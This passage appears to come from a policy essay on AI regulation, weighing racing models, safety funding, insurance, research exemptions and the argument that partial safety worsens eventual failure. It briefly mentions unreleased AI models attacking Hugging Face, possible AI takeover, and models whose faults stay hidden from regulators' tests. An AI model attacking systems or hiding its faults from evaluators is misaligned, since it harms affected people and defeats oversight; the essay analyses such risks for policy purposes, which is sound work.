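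Gan's model gives a more favorable result for restraint by one company. If one of the three companies nearly stops its capabilities research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. This drop is 27 percent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. Uneven rules may therefore still reduce risk, but they lose most of the possible benefit, and the companies that obey them have good reason to stop complying.

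### Drawing money and people away from research

Some donors may decide that their limited money is better spent on a regulator than on research. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a forum post from 2026, urges them to fund policy advocacy and ways to verify treaties. Companies already pay for safety work that protects their business, and the Hugging Face incident gave them stronger reasons to do so. A donor who funds the same kind of work may only replace company money. Guest and colleagues had earlier given public funders the same warning.

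If that is right, moving money out of such research does little harm. Taking money from research that companies have no commercial reason to fund, such as ambitious attempts to solve alignment, would do much more harm, but the post does not argue for that. It also concedes that companies would probably respond to more advocacy with more lobbying. The post recommends a shift in funding but doesn't measure one, so it is not evidence that a regulator would deprive research of money.

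The supply of experts may be a tighter constraint, because an expert who tests models for a government is no longer working on a company's safeguards. But some of the government's work is research that companies can use, such as AISI's study of monitorability.

### Does partial safety make the eventual failure worse?

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) make a more general argument against partial safety measures. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her may mean that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

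Their argument about AI has four premises:

- A serious safety failure will happen at some point. They define one as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at the first failure, because they prevent earlier ones.
- People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

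Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that every safety measure depends on fallible devices and people, including regulators. This is their reply to optimists who reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Safety also becomes harder to improve as it approaches perfection, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger stayed evenly matched on average, danger would sometimes get ahead, and a single such period could be disastrous.

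Others would accept that a failure is coming and try to limit the damage, or hope to learn from it. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne answer that the same fallible people would have to limit the damage, and that lessons may spread too slowly to keep up with AI. They admit they have no decisive answer to the objection that a mild failure would change nothing, while a severe one would end AI development permanently.

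The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Suppose an early failure would do 10 units of harm and a later one 100. A measure that only postpones the failure makes it ten times as bad. But if a measure has more than a 90 percent chance of preventing failure altogether, the expected harm falls below 10. That chance must be higher if the later failure would be even worse.

A partial regulator can remove warnings that might have led to stricter action if it finds minor faults, gets companies to fix them and then approves the models. This also makes AI look safe, which Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne expect to attract money for faster development. Similarly, according to the forum post on funding, poor safety causes incidents like the attack on Hugging Face while AI systems are too weak to take over, but may later cause a takeover.

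A halt has the opposite effect, because it stops AI from becoming more powerful. The third premise therefore doesn't hold while the halt lasts. But a halt helps in the end only if research makes further AI development less dangerous before that development resumes.

The argument is therefore much stronger against an agency that can test models and suggest repairs but can't stop anything, which is roughly the position of AISI and CAISI. It also applies to an agency that can order a halt but whose tests catch only careless failures, because such an agency would approve the models whose faults are best hidden. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne leave the policy conclusions open but mention banning some research and restricting hardware as possibilities.

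### Wider use of safety research, and more demand for it

The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* argues that reckless laboratories, left to themselves, adopt less safety research than careful ones. A regulator, however, can require all of them to use it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. The frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear authority for decisions. The companies may have had reasons other than the deadlines to publish them, but Meta did so even though it had refused to sign Europe's code.

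Karnofsky has found that it is much easier for regulation to require something that companies already do. Safety researchers can therefore persuade one company to adopt a method and then ask legislators to require it of the rest.

Rules can also create a market for evidence of safety. A developer that has to make a safety case must pay someone to test its model and explain the model's behaviour. Compulsory insurance could add to the demand. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which draws on the history of nuclear power, expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers, fund safety research and lobby for stricter regulation. Insurers would almost certainly have to pool their money to cover such large losses, so none of them could leave the research to a competitor.

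Insurance brings back moral hazard because the insurer pays for part of the damage. Pricing and monitoring reduce the problem but don't remove it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) favours a narrow, deep and restrictive insurance requirement over a broad, shallow and permissive one. It also considers the objection that insurance could crowd out rules that act before harm occurs. Losing those rules would seriously weaken a backstop, since a payment after a catastrophe may come too late to help anyone.

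### Time for research

A regulator could help safety researchers most by giving them time. In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability by about 64 percent. The table compares what different rules would achieve.

| Rule for all three companies | Compute spent on capabilities | Time to reach AI that surpasses human scientists | Chance of catastrophe |
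|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Spend 25% of compute on safety, up from 5% | 75% | About 16 months | 54% |
| Limit on capabilities research, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Limit on capabilities research, with no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Extra safety spending helps, but the companies use some of the added safety to race faster. A common limit on capabilities research works better because it removes the reward for getting ahead. Without a common limit, a company accepts another month's delay only if it reduces the danger 33 times as much as the companies would require if they decided together. The company requires more because it could lose the market by delaying, and its rivals would bear part of the loss from a catastrophe.

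The effect of a common limit depends on how dangerous it is to develop AI at full speed. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent, the limit lowers it by 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the main case.

In the model, all the benefit of delay comes from what safety researchers learn. If they learned nothing, slower development would increase the risk, because dangerous systems would be in use for longer before the period ended. Similarly, in the forum post's story about a national ban, researchers spend the pause studying weak systems, and almost none of their work applies to the stronger systems that other countries build. Safety researchers therefore need access to the most capable existing models during a halt.

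### Exemptions, size limits and timing

A general exemption for research would have covered the unreleased models that attacked Hugging Face, and an exemption for safety research alone would encourage people to relabel other work as safety research. A better exemption would depend on what the researchers do. A group that studies an existing model without making it more capable, and keeps it off the internet, could send officials a short notice and begin after ten days unless the officials objected.

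Size limits protect small groups from paperwork, but they also affect how many companies compete. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two racing companies, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. A burdensome licence that drove out smaller frontier developers might therefore slow the race. The forum post illustrates the drawback with a story in which a law bans unlicensed powerful models. Useful open models disappear, everyone has to buy AI from a few large companies, and those companies end up directing the government. Limiting every frontier developer's capabilities research would slow the race more directly, without requiring a monopoly.

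To address Alice's problem, a regulator could require large developers to reserve part of their safety teams' hours for dangers that no test covers, and to let each team report its main worry directly to officials. The regulator should also replace its tests often enough that passing an old one doesn't become a team's whole job.

The Institute for Security and Technology warns that OpenAI's plan for federal regulation could override state laws before CAISI is ready to do its new job, leaving companies temporarily subject to neither. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state requirement in force until the federal rule that replaces it is working. The plan's rules on evaluations, whistleblowers and liability also rely on the term "severe risk", which the plan doesn't define.
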